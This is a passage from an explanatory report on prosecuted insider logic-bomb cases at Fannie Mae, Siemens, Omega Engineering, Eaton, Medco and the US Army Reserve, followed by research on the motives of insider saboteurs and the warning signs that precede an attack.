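Fannie Mae's records identified the user more directly than those at UBS, where dozens of administrators shared a root password. The root session began with a login under Makwana's user name, from his company-assigned laptop on the internal network. Company records showed no reassignment of that laptop since at least July.

Web browsing records also pointed to Makwana. Staff had to enter a personal user name and password to reach the internet, and the company forbade them to share passwords. Eight minutes after the root login, someone using Makwana's details was browsing from the same laptop. An impostor would have needed both his password and his laptop, which he had not yet handed in that afternoon.

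The engineers also restored copies of the servers from 21 October and 25 October. Only the later copy contained the folder of destructive files, so it had been added in the four days between them. According to the logs, Makwana's account had created and edited the files on the afternoon of the 24th.

These records concerned the development server. Someone also had to add the lines to the daily script on the production server, and Nye cited no log entry for that step. She relied instead on the small number of people who had access. (Inman, a property news service, reported that 10 to 20 people could reach the development server, but Nye's figure was for the production server.) She wrote the affidavit only to justify an arrest and said she had left some facts out, so investigators may have had more evidence on this point.

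Two other details were weaker evidence. Engineers thought the names of the malicious files resembled those of temporary files on Makwana's laptop, but by then they already suspected him. He had also emailed relatives in India telling them not to return to the United States. The email could suggest that he expected trouble with the law, but he could equally have sent it because he was on a work visa and had lost his job, or expected to.

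The logs still existed because SK found the code early. CRN reported that Makwana had cleared them to hide his tracks, but Nye described this as something the code would have done on 31 January, so Makwana's plan for avoiding detection depended on the code running.

### What the trial established

Nye signed her affidavit on 6 January 2009, and Makwana was arrested the next day. A grand jury indicted him on 27 January on one count of computer intrusion. He pleaded not guilty on 30 January, the day before his code was set to run.

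Many details of the case come only from the affidavit, which had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed to convict. National Mortgage Professional's *Maryland UNIX Engineer Convicted of Attempting to Destroy Fannie Mae Data* (2010), published after the verdict, gives the prosecutors' shorter account of the trial evidence. According to the prosecutors, analysis of the script, logs and laptop showed that Makwana had transmitted the code on the day of his dismissal and intended it to run on 31 January. They said it was meant to spread through the network and destroy all the data.

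The prosecutors did not mention the blank lines, the chance discovery, the delay in removing his access or the email to his relatives. Some of this probably came up during the five-day trial, but the verdict does not show that the jury accepted every detail in the affidavit. The jurors also did not have to agree with the engineers' forecast of millions of dollars in damage, since the legal threshold was $5,000.

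The published accounts of Makwana's case give almost entirely the prosecution's side. Network Computing's *Fannie Mae Contractor Indicted For Logic Bomb* reports that his public defender, Christopher Nieto, would say only that Makwana planned to plead not guilty, and The Frederick News-Post could not reach Nieto after the sentencing. Reporters at Duronio's trial, by contrast, covered the defence's objections at length.

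The jury convicted Makwana on 4 October 2010. On 17 December, Judge J. Frederick Motz sentenced him to 41 months in prison and three years of supervised release. Duronio had received 97 months. His code did go off, and his jury also convicted him of securities fraud.

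## How did a Siemens contractor's failing spreadsheets go unquestioned for two years?

David Tinley's logic bombs went off repeatedly at a Siemens office in Monroeville, Pennsylvania, between about 2014 and May 2016. The failures looked like ordinary software faults, and each time Siemens called in Tinley, who had caused them, to diagnose and repair them.

### What Tinley built

Siemens hired Tinley as a contractor in 2002 to create automated spreadsheets for power generation projects, according to The Hacker News (2019), a security news site. The office used the spreadsheets to manage orders for electrical equipment.

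The spreadsheets contained scripts that looked up current orders in documents stored elsewhere and updated the spreadsheet to match, according to a report by the technology site ZDNet, based on court documents and quoted in Slashdot's *Siemens Contractor Pleads Guilty To Planting Logic Bomb In Company Spreadsheets*. When the scripts stopped, the file staff used to manage orders no longer updated automatically as orders came in.

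Accounts differ on how long Tinley had worked there. ZDNet reported nearly ten years, while the security company Sophos, also citing court filings, reported fourteen, from 2002 to 2016. Either way, the spreadsheets had worked for years before they began to fail, so Siemens had little reason to distrust Tinley.

### Failure, call-out and repair

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania said in *Siemens Contract Employee Intentionally Damaged Computers by Planting Logic Bombs into Programs* (2019) that Tinley inserted logic bombs into programs he had designed for Siemens, and that these made the programs malfunction after a certain date. Siemens did not know the cause and needed him to fix them.

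Harton (2019), in *Siemens Contract Programmer Faces Prison for Planting "Logic Bombs"*, mentions error messages and on-screen buttons that changed size. According to other news reports, the spreadsheets crashed. A script in a spreadsheet normally runs only while someone has the file open, so staff would have seen these problems while they were working.

Each time Tinley repaired the spreadsheets, he reset the logic bomb to a later date and invoiced Siemens for his time, The Hacker News reported, citing an article by the legal news service Law360. The spreadsheets then worked until the new date, when they failed again.

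Reports differ on how often this happened. Signorini (2019), in *Harrison City man sentenced to federal prison, probation in 'logic bomb' case*, reported problems about every three months. TNW's *Siemens contractor pleads guilty to planting 'logic bomb' in spreadsheet software* (2019) reported that the logic bombs went off every couple of years, and Harton wrote that Tinley postponed them by a few years at a time. The three-month figure fits the case better. Prosecutors dated the offence from around 2014 to about 13 May 2016. That period allows roughly six to ten failures at three-month intervals, but only one or two at two-year intervals, which would hardly account for the repeated call-outs that all the reports describe.

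Sophos suggested two reasons why a programmer might prefer delayed faults to immediate ones. A program full of bugs during development makes him look incompetent. The customer may also give up on it at that stage, but is less likely to abandon a program the office already relies on.

### Why the faults looked ordinary

UBS knew at once that something extraordinary had happened when Duronio's code ran. At Monroeville, only a few files malfunctioned, and they worked again after Tinley dealt with them. Most office workers have seen a spreadsheet crash, and once the files worked, the staff had no reason to keep looking for a cause.

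The code was also easiest to find during a repair, when a programmer had the scripts open and was looking for the fault. At Siemens that programmer was Tinley, and his employers could see that the spreadsheet had failed and now worked, but they depended on him to know what had gone wrong and how it had been fixed.

A password kept other people out of the scripts. Several Slashdot readers wrote that anyone could easily remove the passwords on scripts in older Excel files. If Tinley's files were of that kind, Siemens's technical staff could perhaps have opened the scripts without him. But until May 2016 they apparently had no reason to override a contractor who always fixed the problem.

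When readers asked why Siemens had no code review, Paul Ducklin of Sophos pointed out that the work was closer to keeping Excel running for the sales staff than to software development in the usual sense. He also imagined a customer answering a demand to read the code with "You don't hire a dog and bark yourself." A company with strict rules for the programs its developers write may have none for a spreadsheet that one department commissioned from one man, even if orders depend on it.

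Another Sophos reader suggested a simpler check: saving a copy of the file before each repair and comparing it with the repaired version. If Tinley had only changed a date, the comparison would have shown it. Even someone who could not write scripts might then have asked why an order spreadsheet needed a date after which it stopped working, and Tinley would have had trouble answering after a second repair of the same kind.

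### Honest faults that keep to a timetable

A failure that depends on the date does not prove sabotage. Readers of Schneier's post on the case gave examples of honest errors that look much the same, including a counter that fills up. A 32-bit counter can hold about 4.29 billion different values, so if it advances 8,000 times a second, it runs out after about 149 hours. Software that depends on it may then fail, and will fail again 149 hours after each restart.

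Clive Robinson, another of Schneier's readers, wrote that a former employer had wrongly accused him of planting a logic bomb. He had left a small program behind when his contract as a system administrator ended. A colleague had copied it without asking and built a business system around it. A couple of years later, an operating system upgrade exposed a fault in the way the system handled dates, and Robinson's program stopped working. The company demanded the source code and threatened him with prosecution. His story is unconfirmed and gives only his side, but it shows how a company can mistake an honest fault for sabotage when the author has gone and nobody else understands the program.

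One of Schneier's readers wondered why Tinley had not made his code look like a mistake. Part of the answer may be that his repairs, taken together, are much harder to explain as accidents than any one failure. A programmer who finds that an old date is breaking his program would normally remove or correct the test. More than once, Tinley changed the date and left the test in place.

### The urgent order

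In May 2016 a spreadsheet failed while Tinley was on holiday in another state. Siemens had an urgent order to put through and could not wait for him, so he gave the staff the administrator password to unlock the spreadsheet and fix it themselves. They found the logic bombs in its scripts.

Prosecutors did not mention the holiday, the order or the password in their announcements. These details come from Law360, and most of the other outlets repeated its report, so their articles are not independent evidence. The timing is consistent with the prosecutors' account that the offence ended on or about 13 May 2016.

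Tinley may have set the May date before he planned his trip, although several readers of the news reports thought it foolish of him to be away on a date he had chosen. If he was postponing the failures by about three months, he would have set the date in about February. He may also have expected the staff to put up with a broken spreadsheet until he returned, as they presumably would have without the urgent order.

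When staff asked for the password, Ducklin thought that refusing would have exposed the contractor, who gambled on handing it over. The staff read the hidden code, though they might have worked around the fault without touching it, or deleted it along with everything near it without realising what it was.

Siemens discovered the sabotage because the spreadsheet failed while Tinley was on holiday and the company had an urgent order. Tinley would have moved the date again if the spreadsheet had failed a week before his holiday. With a less urgent order, Siemens could have waited for him. Some employers require staff to take leave so that a colleague has to do their work for a time, and Tinley's holiday had the same effect by accident.

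A commenter under Schneier's post described a similar discovery from many years earlier. A programmer had hidden code in a customer's database system that would overwrite records at random unless he reset it, so he kept finding reasons to visit, such as upgrades and friendly check-ups. The customer learned of the code when the programmer missed a reset and it ran. The commenter gave no names, so nobody can check the story. In both accounts, the programmer's regular attention kept the customer from finding the hidden code.

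### Dependence on one maintainer

CBS News' *Harrison City Man Pleads Guilty To Intentionally Damaging Protected Computers* (2019) described Tinley as the only person able to fix the malfunctions. Depending on him would have been a risk for Siemens even if he had been honest, because he could have fallen ill, retired or raised his price. Sophos advised companies to treat a contractor's refusal to show them his code as a warning sign, and to worry about anyone who becomes a single point of failure, whether or not that person means harm.

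Sophos's readers discussed code escrow as a remedy, in which a third party keeps a copy of the source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business or stops maintaining the program. Ducklin warned that source code alone is rarely enough, since the customer also needs the tools and instructions to build a working program from it. A reader who had helped negotiate such a deal recalled that a large company had refused escrow because court hearings had delayed earlier releases by months. The company insisted on its own store of the code, run by vetted employees who had no contact with the developers.

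The arrangement could have been much simpler for a spreadsheet, because the scripts are inside the file and need no separate build tools. Siemens needed a copy of the password and someone who could read the scripts. The password alone would not have exposed the logic bombs, but it would have let staff examine the first failure without asking Tinley's permission.

### Plea and sentence

Prosecutors charged Tinley in May 2019, three years after the discovery. On 19 July he pleaded guilty before Judge Peter Phipps to one count of intentional damage to a protected computer. The charge carried a maximum of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine. In December, Judge William Stickman sentenced him to six months in prison and two years of supervised release, and fined him $7,500, according to *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), from the same U.S.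 Attorney's Office.

That announcement did not mention restitution. Signorini, citing a sentencing memorandum, reported that Tinley paid Siemens $42,000 for a full review of its systems. Harton added that Tinley had agreed in his plea to give up two laptops.

The $42,000 was the cost of finding out how far the damage went. It excluded lost orders and the repair fees Siemens had paid, and prosecutors published no figure for either. They used this cost to argue that the case passed the $5,000 felony threshold. At Fannie Mae, the cost of checking for further damage had also been enough to pass it.

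Some Slashdot readers doubted that Tinley had committed this crime, since he broke only spreadsheets he had written himself. The law's wording gives that argument little support, because it protects programs as well as data. But Tinley pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether a programmer damages a computer by making his own program stop.

### Money or protection?

Most reporters wrote that Tinley wanted more work. Varine, in *Harrison City man pleads guilty to 'logic bombing' Siemens software*, called the sabotage an attempt to get extra contracts. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Programmer Guilty After Scheming Siemens with 'Logic Bombs'* attributed a similar claim to prosecutors, that he arranged the malfunctions so that Siemens would have to bring him back. In their own announcements, prosecutors were more cautious. They said that Siemens had needed Tinley to make the repairs,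 but did not say that he had planted the code for this reason, and a conviction did not depend on his motive.

Tinley's lawyers denied that he was after money. They said he was protecting a program he owned, according to TNW, which relied on Law360. A licence lock can do that lawfully if the customer agrees to it, but according to the court filing quoted by Sophos, Tinley acted without Siemens's knowledge or authorisation. The password already made his scripts difficult to copy. The date added a way to stop Siemens from using the program without him, which would have protected his income as well as his code.

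Signorini found that the defence had offered another explanation in its filings: the code produced messages when Siemens employees used the programs incorrectly. This could account for some of the error messages, but it is hard to reconcile with the facts behind the guilty plea. According to those facts, the malfunctions depended on a date, and an employee is as likely to make a mistake before that date as after it.

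Harton also reported that the contractor's lawyers argued he had never made any money from the repairs, but ZDNet and The Hacker News both wrote that he charged for them. The invoices would settle whether he charged, but they would not prove his motive, since a contractor who only wanted to protect his program might still bill for his time.

### A saboteur who stayed

Tinley was still working for Siemens and, if prosecutors were right about his motive, expected to be paid for fixing the spreadsheets, so his logic bombs had to do damage that he could undo quickly. A payload that erased the order records might have led Siemens to bring in outside investigators or replace the spreadsheets. Duronio and Makwana did not have this constraint because they did not need UBS or Fannie Mae to recover.

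The delay gave Siemens a period of normal service after each repair, which made the repair look successful. It did not distance Tinley from the damage, since he came to fix it each time.

Ending an insider's access on the day he leaves might have stopped Makwana, but it would not have stopped Tinley, because Siemens wanted him to have access and kept asking him to use it. But Tinley ran a risk that Makwana and Duronio did not. Someone else could have opened his scripts each time the spreadsheets failed, whereas Duronio's code only had to stay hidden until one Monday morning.

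## What do other prosecuted cases add?

UBS restored most of its damaged servers from backup tapes, and Siemens got its spreadsheets working again after every failure. Omega Engineering, a New Jersey maker of measuring instruments and control equipment for customers including the US Navy and NASA, never recovered the roughly 1,200 programs that a logic bomb deleted on 31 July 1996. Timothy Lloyd, the administrator convicted of planting the bomb, had also been in charge of the backups.

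### Control of the only backups

Lloyd was Omega's only system administrator. In September 1995 he installed a network that put all the company's information on one central file server, including the instructions for the machines that made its products. *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd* (Sloviter, 2001), the appeals court's opinion, summarises the trial evidence. According to the government, Lloyd alone copied the server's contents to tape, and nobody supervised him.

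Government witnesses testified that in late June 1996 Lloyd began a "clean up" of the manufacturing department's computers. Employees had to save their files to the server and could no longer make their own backups. Courtney Walsh, who had replaced Lloyd as head of the department, objected that removing programs from the individual computers could crash the whole system, but Lloyd went ahead. If the witnesses were right, Omega then depended on a single server and on tapes that only Lloyd handled. An honest administrator might have made the same change, since one server is easier to back up than many separate computers.

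At about the same time, Lloyd's supervisor, James Ferguson, decided to fire him over repeated complaints that he had shoved and verbally abused colleagues. Ferguson was afraid that nobody else would be able to get into the network, so he asked Lloyd to give three people access, including Ferguson. Lloyd never did, but Omega still fired him on 10 July and escorted him out immediately. The server failed to start three weeks later.

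The payload resembled a Microsoft program for deleting whole folders, adapted to Omega's Novell network. It also "purged" the files so that nobody could restore them. Robert Hackett of the data recovery company Ontrack told the jury that deleting a file was like putting a sheet of paper in the bin, and purging it was like shredding the paper and throwing the pieces in the air. Local programmers and Ontrack both failed to recover the programs.

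Ferguson repeatedly asked Lloyd for backup tapes. Lloyd said he had none, and Ferguson found none at Lloyd's house. On 23 August the Secret Service searched the house and found two missing backup tapes and a master hard drive from the file server. Someone had reformatted the tapes, which prepares them for reuse, so they did not help Omega.

The loss of one server's files caused damage, lost contracts and lost productivity that the U.S. Department of Justice put at more than $10 million after the verdict. Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison* added $2 million for reprogramming and reported that the attack eventually led to 80 layoffs.

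The losses and layoffs match those of the unnamed defence manufacturer in the *Insider Threat Study*, so that company was probably Omega.

### Three tests before the real date

Greg Olson, who ran Ontrack's data recovery services worldwide, testified that the code would start deleting files the first time anyone tried to log in after 30 July 1996. The trigger therefore combined a date with an event, the login.

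Olson also found that someone had tested the code on 21 February, 21 April and 30 May, so it had existed for more than five months before it destroyed Omega's programs. Lloyd's time cards showed that he had stayed late on the test dates or just days earlier. Later in her opinion, Sloviter wrote that he had stayed late on each occasion, which is a little stronger than her own description of the cards.

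The tests gave prosecutors three more dates to compare with Lloyd's movements, but they also complicated the question of motive, because the first took place four months before Ferguson decided to fire him. Prosecutors argued that Lloyd had expected to be dismissed since May 1995, when he was transferred to a job without supervisory duties, and that a smaller raise than usual in February 1996 had confirmed his expectation. His lawyer pointed out that the accompanying review had rated him 7 out of 10, meaning "often exceeds expectations". Ferguson had also recommended Lloyd warmly to another employer, W. L. Gore, although at the trial Ferguson called the reference nothing but lies.

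Lloyd had spoken to Gore at a job fair a few days before the third test and was willing to take a pay cut of up to $12,000 a year to work there. That suggests he expected to leave Omega by the end of May, but it does not explain why he would have tested a logic bomb in February.

The lawyers also disagreed about who could have planted the code. Government witnesses said only Lloyd had supervisory access, the Novell equivalent of root access. One of the programmers who had tried to recover the files acknowledged under cross-examination that at least seven employees had it. Richard McKee, who had helped Lloyd install the network, testified that anyone who logged in had supervisory rights. Two former employees said they had kept copies of their files on floppy disks and that their computers still worked after the crash, so the "clean up" cannot have been as thorough as prosecutors claimed.

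As in Duronio's case, a search of the defendant's home produced better evidence than the access records. Olson found that a hard drive from Lloyd's house contained the same strings of commands as the program that had deleted Omega's files. It is not entirely clear which drive this was. Sloviter refers at one point to the drive of a computer found in the house, but the agents had also seized the master drive from Omega's file server. A copy on Lloyd's own computer would connect him with the code more directly than a copy on the server drive.

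On the day of the crash, Lloyd told Gore that "everybody's job at Omega is in jeopardy" while supporting a friend's application to work there. The friend still worked at Omega and could have told him about the crash, but Sloviter listed the remark among the evidence that the defence had not challenged.

### A conviction overturned and restored

In May 2000, after deliberating for 12 hours over three days, the jury convicted Lloyd of computer sabotage and acquitted him of transporting stolen equipment. Three days later, a juror, Francis Simpson, called the court to say she was uncomfortable with her vote. Over the weekend before the verdict, she had seen a television report about the Love Bug, an email virus thought to have started in the Philippines. The report made her think Lloyd could have set off the bomb without being near the server.

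Judge William Walls ordered a new trial. Prosecutors had argued that Lloyd sabotaged the system before he was fired, and Walls thought the news report might lead an average juror to convict him on the different theory that he had done it remotely.

The appeals court reversed that order on 12 October 2001 and reinstated the conviction. Under the federal rules of evidence, a judge may ask whether outside information reached a juror, but not how it affected the juror's vote. Walls had asked Simpson several times about the effect on her vote, and she had given contradictory answers. The appeals court disregarded those answers and considered how the report would probably have affected an average juror.

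The appeals court decided that the news story would have made no difference. Nobody at the trial had claimed that Lloyd attacked the server remotely, and prosecutors had argued that he planted the code while he still worked there. Sloviter added that the story could just as easily have helped Lloyd, by suggesting that someone without direct access had done it. Lloyd's own lawyer had argued that he could not be responsible because he had no direct access after his dismissal. That would be a good defence if he were accused of deleting files on 31 July, but he was accused of planting the code months earlier.

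Lloyd was sentenced in late February 2002, more than five years after the crash. CNET reported a term of 41 months (Bowman, 2002), and Computerworld reported that he also had to pay more than $2 million in restitution.

### A trigger tied to the saboteur's own account

Lloyd set his trigger date without knowing when Omega would fire him, and it fell 20 days after his dismissal. Davis Lu did not have to predict when he would lose his job, because he wrote code that would lock out his employer's other users if the company disabled his account.

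Lu, a software developer, had worked since November 2007 for a company based in Beachwood, Ohio. Prosecutors did not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) cited a Cleveland.com report that identified it as Eaton, a multinational power management company. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, Lu began to sabotage the company's systems.

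Lu's first attacks took effect before he was dismissed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes code that repeatedly started new threads without ending them. A thread is a task that a program runs alongside others, and a server can handle only a limited number. When Lu's code reached that limit, the server crashed or stopped responding. He also deleted co-workers' profile files. Prosecutors said that by 4 August 2019 he had introduced code that caused crashes and blocked logins.

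The lockout code depended on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for keeping a central list of an organisation's user accounts. Companies use it to control who can log in, and they disable a person's account there to end their access. Lu named the code with an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", and it did nothing while his account was enabled.

On 9 September 2019 the company put Lu on leave, told him to hand in his laptop and disabled his account. The code then locked out thousands of users around the world. If the 4 August date applies to the lockout code as well as to the crashes, that code had been dormant for at least five weeks.

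Removing access promptly might have stopped Makwana at Fannie Mae, but at Eaton it set off the payload. Leaving a suspected saboteur's account open could let him do more damage, so an employer could instead look for code that refers to the account before disabling it.

In a second announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, the local prosecutors wrote that the company had terminated Lu on 9 September, but they also gave October 2019 as the end of his employment. The first version, in which he was on leave, therefore fits better. The difference matters because companies also disable accounts during leave or an investigation. Code like Lu's cannot distinguish these from a dismissal, and his seems to have gone off while he was still an employee.

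Unlike Duronio, Lu gave his programs names that made his intent easier to prove. Besides the code with his initials, investigators found a program called "Hakai", which prosecutors translated from Japanese as "destruction", and another called "HunShui", from a Chinese word for sleep or lethargy. A programmer could write a runaway loop by mistake, but would struggle to explain code that made a company's logins depend on whether his own account was enabled.

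On the day he had to return his laptop, Lu deleted encrypted data and ran a command that stopped forensic software from recovering it. His search history was still available, and it showed that he had looked up how to gain greater privileges, hide running programs and delete files quickly. Neither announcement explains how the company traced the lockout to his code, or whether it was already investigating the earlier crashes when it put him on leave.

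The FBI arrested Lu in April 2021. In March 2025, a jury convicted him of intentional damage to protected computers, and he faced up to ten years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). On 21 August 2025, Judge Pamela Barker sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, and left restitution for a later decision. Prosecutors put the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars, far below Omega's, even though the lockout affected many more people. They did not accuse Lu of destroying the company's only copies of anything.

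### A trigger that failed

Yung-Hsun Lin's logic bomb failed on the date he had chosen, so he repaired it and set it for the same date a year later. Lin was a system administrator at Medco Health Solutions, a New Jersey company that managed prescription drug benefits. Its roughly 70 Unix servers held a database that pharmacists routinely checked for dangerous drug combinations before giving a patient a new prescription.

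Medco separated from its parent company, Merck, in August 2003 and planned to lay off some of its administrators. According to the indictment, U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yung-Hsun Lin*, Lin wrote in an email on 2 October that he was unsure whether he would survive the layoffs. The next day he changed existing scripts and added code to delete almost everything on the servers. U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Systems Administrator Gets 30 Months in Prison for Planting "Logic Bomb"* (2008) instead dates the planting to 2 October. Lin set the code to run on 23 April 2004, his birthday.

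On 6 October Medco laid off four administrators and kept Lin. He could have removed his logic bomb that day without anyone knowing it had existed. A month later he edited the script that would trigger it but did not change the trigger date.

On 23 April the trigger worked, but an error in the code stopped it from deleting anything. The indictment does not mention anyone at Medco noticing. The faulty code stayed on the servers for almost five months until Lin corrected it between 20 and 22 September 2004 and set it to run on 23 April 2005. His fear of being laid off explains why he wrote the bomb, but he repaired it nearly a year after he survived the layoffs, and prosecutors offered no separate motive for the repair.

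Lin waited for his next birthday, which gave his colleagues another seven months to find the code. On 1 January 2005, an administrator investigating a system error discovered it inside other scripts, and Medco's security staff disabled it. It had been on the servers for 15 months. A colleague also found the Fannie Mae code while looking at a file for another reason, but that reason is not known. Prosecutors did not say whether Lin's changes had caused the error at Medco.

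Lloyd had tested his code three times, and it worked. Prosecutors did not describe any test by Lin before the first date. An administrator who wants to wipe every server cannot safely test the whole payload on those servers. After a failure, the danger remains while the author still works there and can correct the mistake.

The indictment had two counts, one concerning financial loss and the other the possible effect on patients' diagnosis and treatment. U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Systems Administrator Admits Planting "Logic Bomb" in Company Computers* (2007) reports that Lin pleaded guilty on 19 September 2007 to one count of transmitting code with the intent to cause more than $5,000 in damage. On 8 January 2008, Judge Jose Linares sentenced him to 30 months in prison and ordered him to pay Medco $81,200. Prosecutors believed this was the longest federal sentence so far for an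 attempt to damage a computer system, and Makwana received a longer one almost three years later.

### Sabotage during a change of contractor

Mittesh Das's code had the shortest dormant period of the four. From 2012 he was the lead subcontractor on a program that handled pay and personnel records for nearly 200,000 US Army reservists. The Army then put the contract out to bid again and awarded it to another company, which was to take over on 24 November 2014.

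The U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Man Sentenced for Compromising U.S. Army Computer Program* states that Das inserted the logic bomb in the days before the handover and that it began to take effect the day after. Army Times (2016) reported that the indictment dated the offence to around 21–23 November, Friday to Sunday. The code was therefore dormant for only two to four days.

Even this short delay moved the failures into the new contractor's second day. The timing could easily have led people to blame the failures on his successors' inexperience, though prosecutors did not accuse Das of intending this. The damage also grew gradually, so the first symptoms would have been less alarming than the sudden loss of every file.

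In December 2014, an Army Reserve spokesman blamed a "glitch" in the software for late payments to reservists, according to Army Times (2017). The delays averaged about 17 days. Prosecutors did not say when the code was discovered, so the spokesman may have spoken before anyone suspected sabotage, or the Army may have preferred not to mention it.

Staff found the suspicious code through standard troubleshooting and called in the Army's criminal investigators. Das no longer ran the system, so, unlike Tinley, he could not control the repair. His successors had to find the cause themselves and had no reason to protect his work.

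Das had been responsible for the program for two years, so finding one piece of malicious code did not show that the rest was safe. Removing the code, restoring the data and searching the whole system for anything else he might have left cost about $2.6 million in labour.

A jury convicted Das on 20 September 2017. In September 2018, Judge Malcolm Howard sentenced him to two years in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $1.5 million in restitution.

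### The four cases compared

| Insider and victim | Trigger | Dormant period | Discovery | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Lloyd, Omega Engineering | First login after 30 July 1996 | More than five months | Server would not start | More than $10 million | Convicted 2000; new trial ordered, then conviction reinstated 2001; 41 months |
| Yung-Hsun Lin, Medco Health | 23 April 2004; reset to 23 April 2005 | Over six months to the first date; 15 months to discovery | Colleague investigating a system error | No data deleted; $81,200 restitution | Pleaded guilty 2007; 30 months |
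| Mittesh Das, US Army Reserve | Took effect the day after the contract handover | Two to four days | Troubleshooting after failures | About $2.6 million in labour | Convicted 2017; 24 months |
| Davis Lu, Eaton | His own account being disabled | Probably at least five weeks | Users locked out worldwide | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Convicted 2025; 48 months |

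## Who plants such code, and what warnings come first?

Most of the insiders described so far had lost something at work, or expected to, before they planted their code. Lloyd and Lu had lost responsibilities, Das had lost a contract and Makwana had just lost his job. Duronio had reason to expect a smaller bonus, and Lin expected a layoff that never came. Only Tinley seems to have had no such complaint. Seven prosecutions cannot show how typical this is, but the Secret Service and CERT looked for common patterns in the 49 incidents in their 2005 study.

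### How the researchers chose their cases

Keeney and colleagues searched news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and kept only incidents in the United States in sectors the government calls critical infrastructure, such as banking, telecommunications, food or public health. They included only insiders whose main goal was to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person. They left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information, so they might have excluded a case like Tinley's.

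The sample leans towards technology companies and small organisations. Information and telecommunications accounted for 63% of the 49 cases, and banking and finance for 8%. Of the 46 organisations whose size the researchers knew, 19 had 100 or fewer employees.

For each case, the researchers worked backwards from the damage to when the insider first thought of causing it. They read investigative and court files and interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 law enforcement or prosecutors' offices. They interviewed only one of the insiders, so their information about motives came mostly from the victims and investigators.

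Logic bombs probably appeared in only a minority of the cases. In 27% of the cases, the insider took technical steps to set up the attack, which could mean building and testing a logic bomb, sabotaging backups or installing backdoors. Many of the other insiders logged in and did the damage by hand.

### Former employees with a grievance

The study's percentages do not all refer to the same group. Keeney and colleagues left a case out of a percentage if they lacked the relevant information, and added a footnote when this affected more than 10% of the cases. If a percentage for all cases has no such footnote, it should therefore cover at least 45 of the 49.

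| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Former employee or contractor at the time of the incident | 59% | All cases |
| Left because the employer fired them | 48% | Former employees and contractors |
| Left by resigning | 38% | Former employees and contractors |
| Held a technical job | 86% | All cases |
| Had system administrator access when hired | 57% | All cases |
| Had other privileged access when hired | 33% | All cases |
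| Still had authorised access at the time of the incident | 43% | All cases |
| Acted after a specific triggering event | 92% | All cases |
| Triggering event was the end of their employment | 47% | Cases with a triggering event |
| Held a grievance beforehand | 85% | All cases |
| Grievance was about work | 92% | Insiders with a grievance |
| Wanted revenge, at least in part | 84% | All cases |
| Planned the harm in advance | 62% | All cases |
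| Had already worried someone by their behaviour | 80% | All cases |
| Behaviour had consequences for them | 74% | Insiders whose behaviour had worried someone |
| Had a disciplinary record | 31% | The 42 insiders with data |

The typical insider in the study was a technical employee with powerful access who had already left. However, an insider may plant a logic bomb while still employed and leave before it does any damage. Omega had already fired Lloyd, for example, when his bomb went off.

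The figure for revenge is high partly because the researchers excluded people who mainly wanted money, which left revenge as the likely main motive among the rest.

The 80% figure for worrying behaviour is less useful as a warning than it looks, because the behaviour included lateness, absence, arguments with colleagues and poor work. The study's press release, the U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Release Report Analyzing Acts of Insider Sabotage* (2005), called it "unusual behavior", but most managers could name someone who is often late or argues with colleagues.

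More specific signs were less common. In 20% of all cases the insider had directly threatened to harm the organisation or a person, nearly always in conversation with somebody other than the target. In 37% the planning was noticeable, usually online. Other people knew something about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases, and in 64% of those they included co-workers. A colleague's report that someone plans to damage the servers is much stronger evidence than a poor attendance record, but in most cases apparently nobody could have made such a report.

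### From expectation to attack

Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, tried to explain how a trusted employee comes to commit sabotage. They used system dynamics, a way of modelling how causes feed back on one another over time. For their training workshops, they also invented a company, iAssemble, whose system administrator, Ian, goes through the stages of the model.

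Ian has had complete control of the company's systems for four years and, with his employer's encouragement, has come to expect that he will keep it. In the model, lax management raises such expectations further, because each freedom leads an employee to expect more. Moore and colleagues add that some people's expectations rise faster than others' because of their personal predispositions.

A precipitating event then takes away some of the freedom or recognition the employee has come to expect. The event may be ordinary, such as a new supervisor who starts enforcing rules that everyone had ignored. In Ian's case, iAssemble gives the new post of lead administrator to someone else. The gap between what he expected and what he got, called the unmet expectation, makes him disgruntled.

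Disgruntlement often shows first in the employee's behaviour. He argues with colleagues, misses work or does his job badly, and managers respond with sanctions such as a reprimand, a demotion or reduced access. In the model, sanctions may stop the bad behaviour, or make the employee angrier and lead to more of it. The outcome depends largely on the person, so a manager cannot safely assume that a reprimand has solved the problem.

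The employee may meanwhile prepare an attack and acquire hidden access paths, which are ways into important systems that the organisation does not know about, such as a secret account or a colleague's password. Ian plants a logic bomb on the day iAssemble fires him, using a co-worker's account whose password he has known for months. Hidden paths make preparations harder to notice, and an employee who sees that nobody has noticed may go further. Moore and colleagues count the logic bomb itself as a hidden access path, because it lets the insider act inside the network after the company has closed all his connections.

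Managers who trust their staff may let monitoring lapse and then find fewer warning signs. This makes the risk seem low, so they trust their staff even more. The researchers call this the trust trap.

In many of the real cases, dismissal or demotion was the last precipitating event before the attack. A week after Ian leaves, his bomb deletes the programs that iAssemble depends on. Moore and colleagues advise companies to close all of an employee's access paths before telling him he has lost his job, though this would not have helped against a trigger like Lu's.

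Moore and colleagues saw the model's main elements in a majority of their cases. The model describes what may push an employee towards sabotage, but it does not estimate how many disgruntled employees commit it.

### Seven observations from 30 cases

Moore and colleagues also made seven general observations about insider sabotage. The supporting figures come from the cases they used for the model, unless otherwise noted in the table.

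| Observation | Support |
|---|---|
| Most insiders had personal predispositions that raised their risk | All insiders |
| Most were disgruntled because of unmet expectations | All insiders had unmet expectations |
| Stressful events, including sanctions, made sabotage more likely | 97% had experienced at least one |
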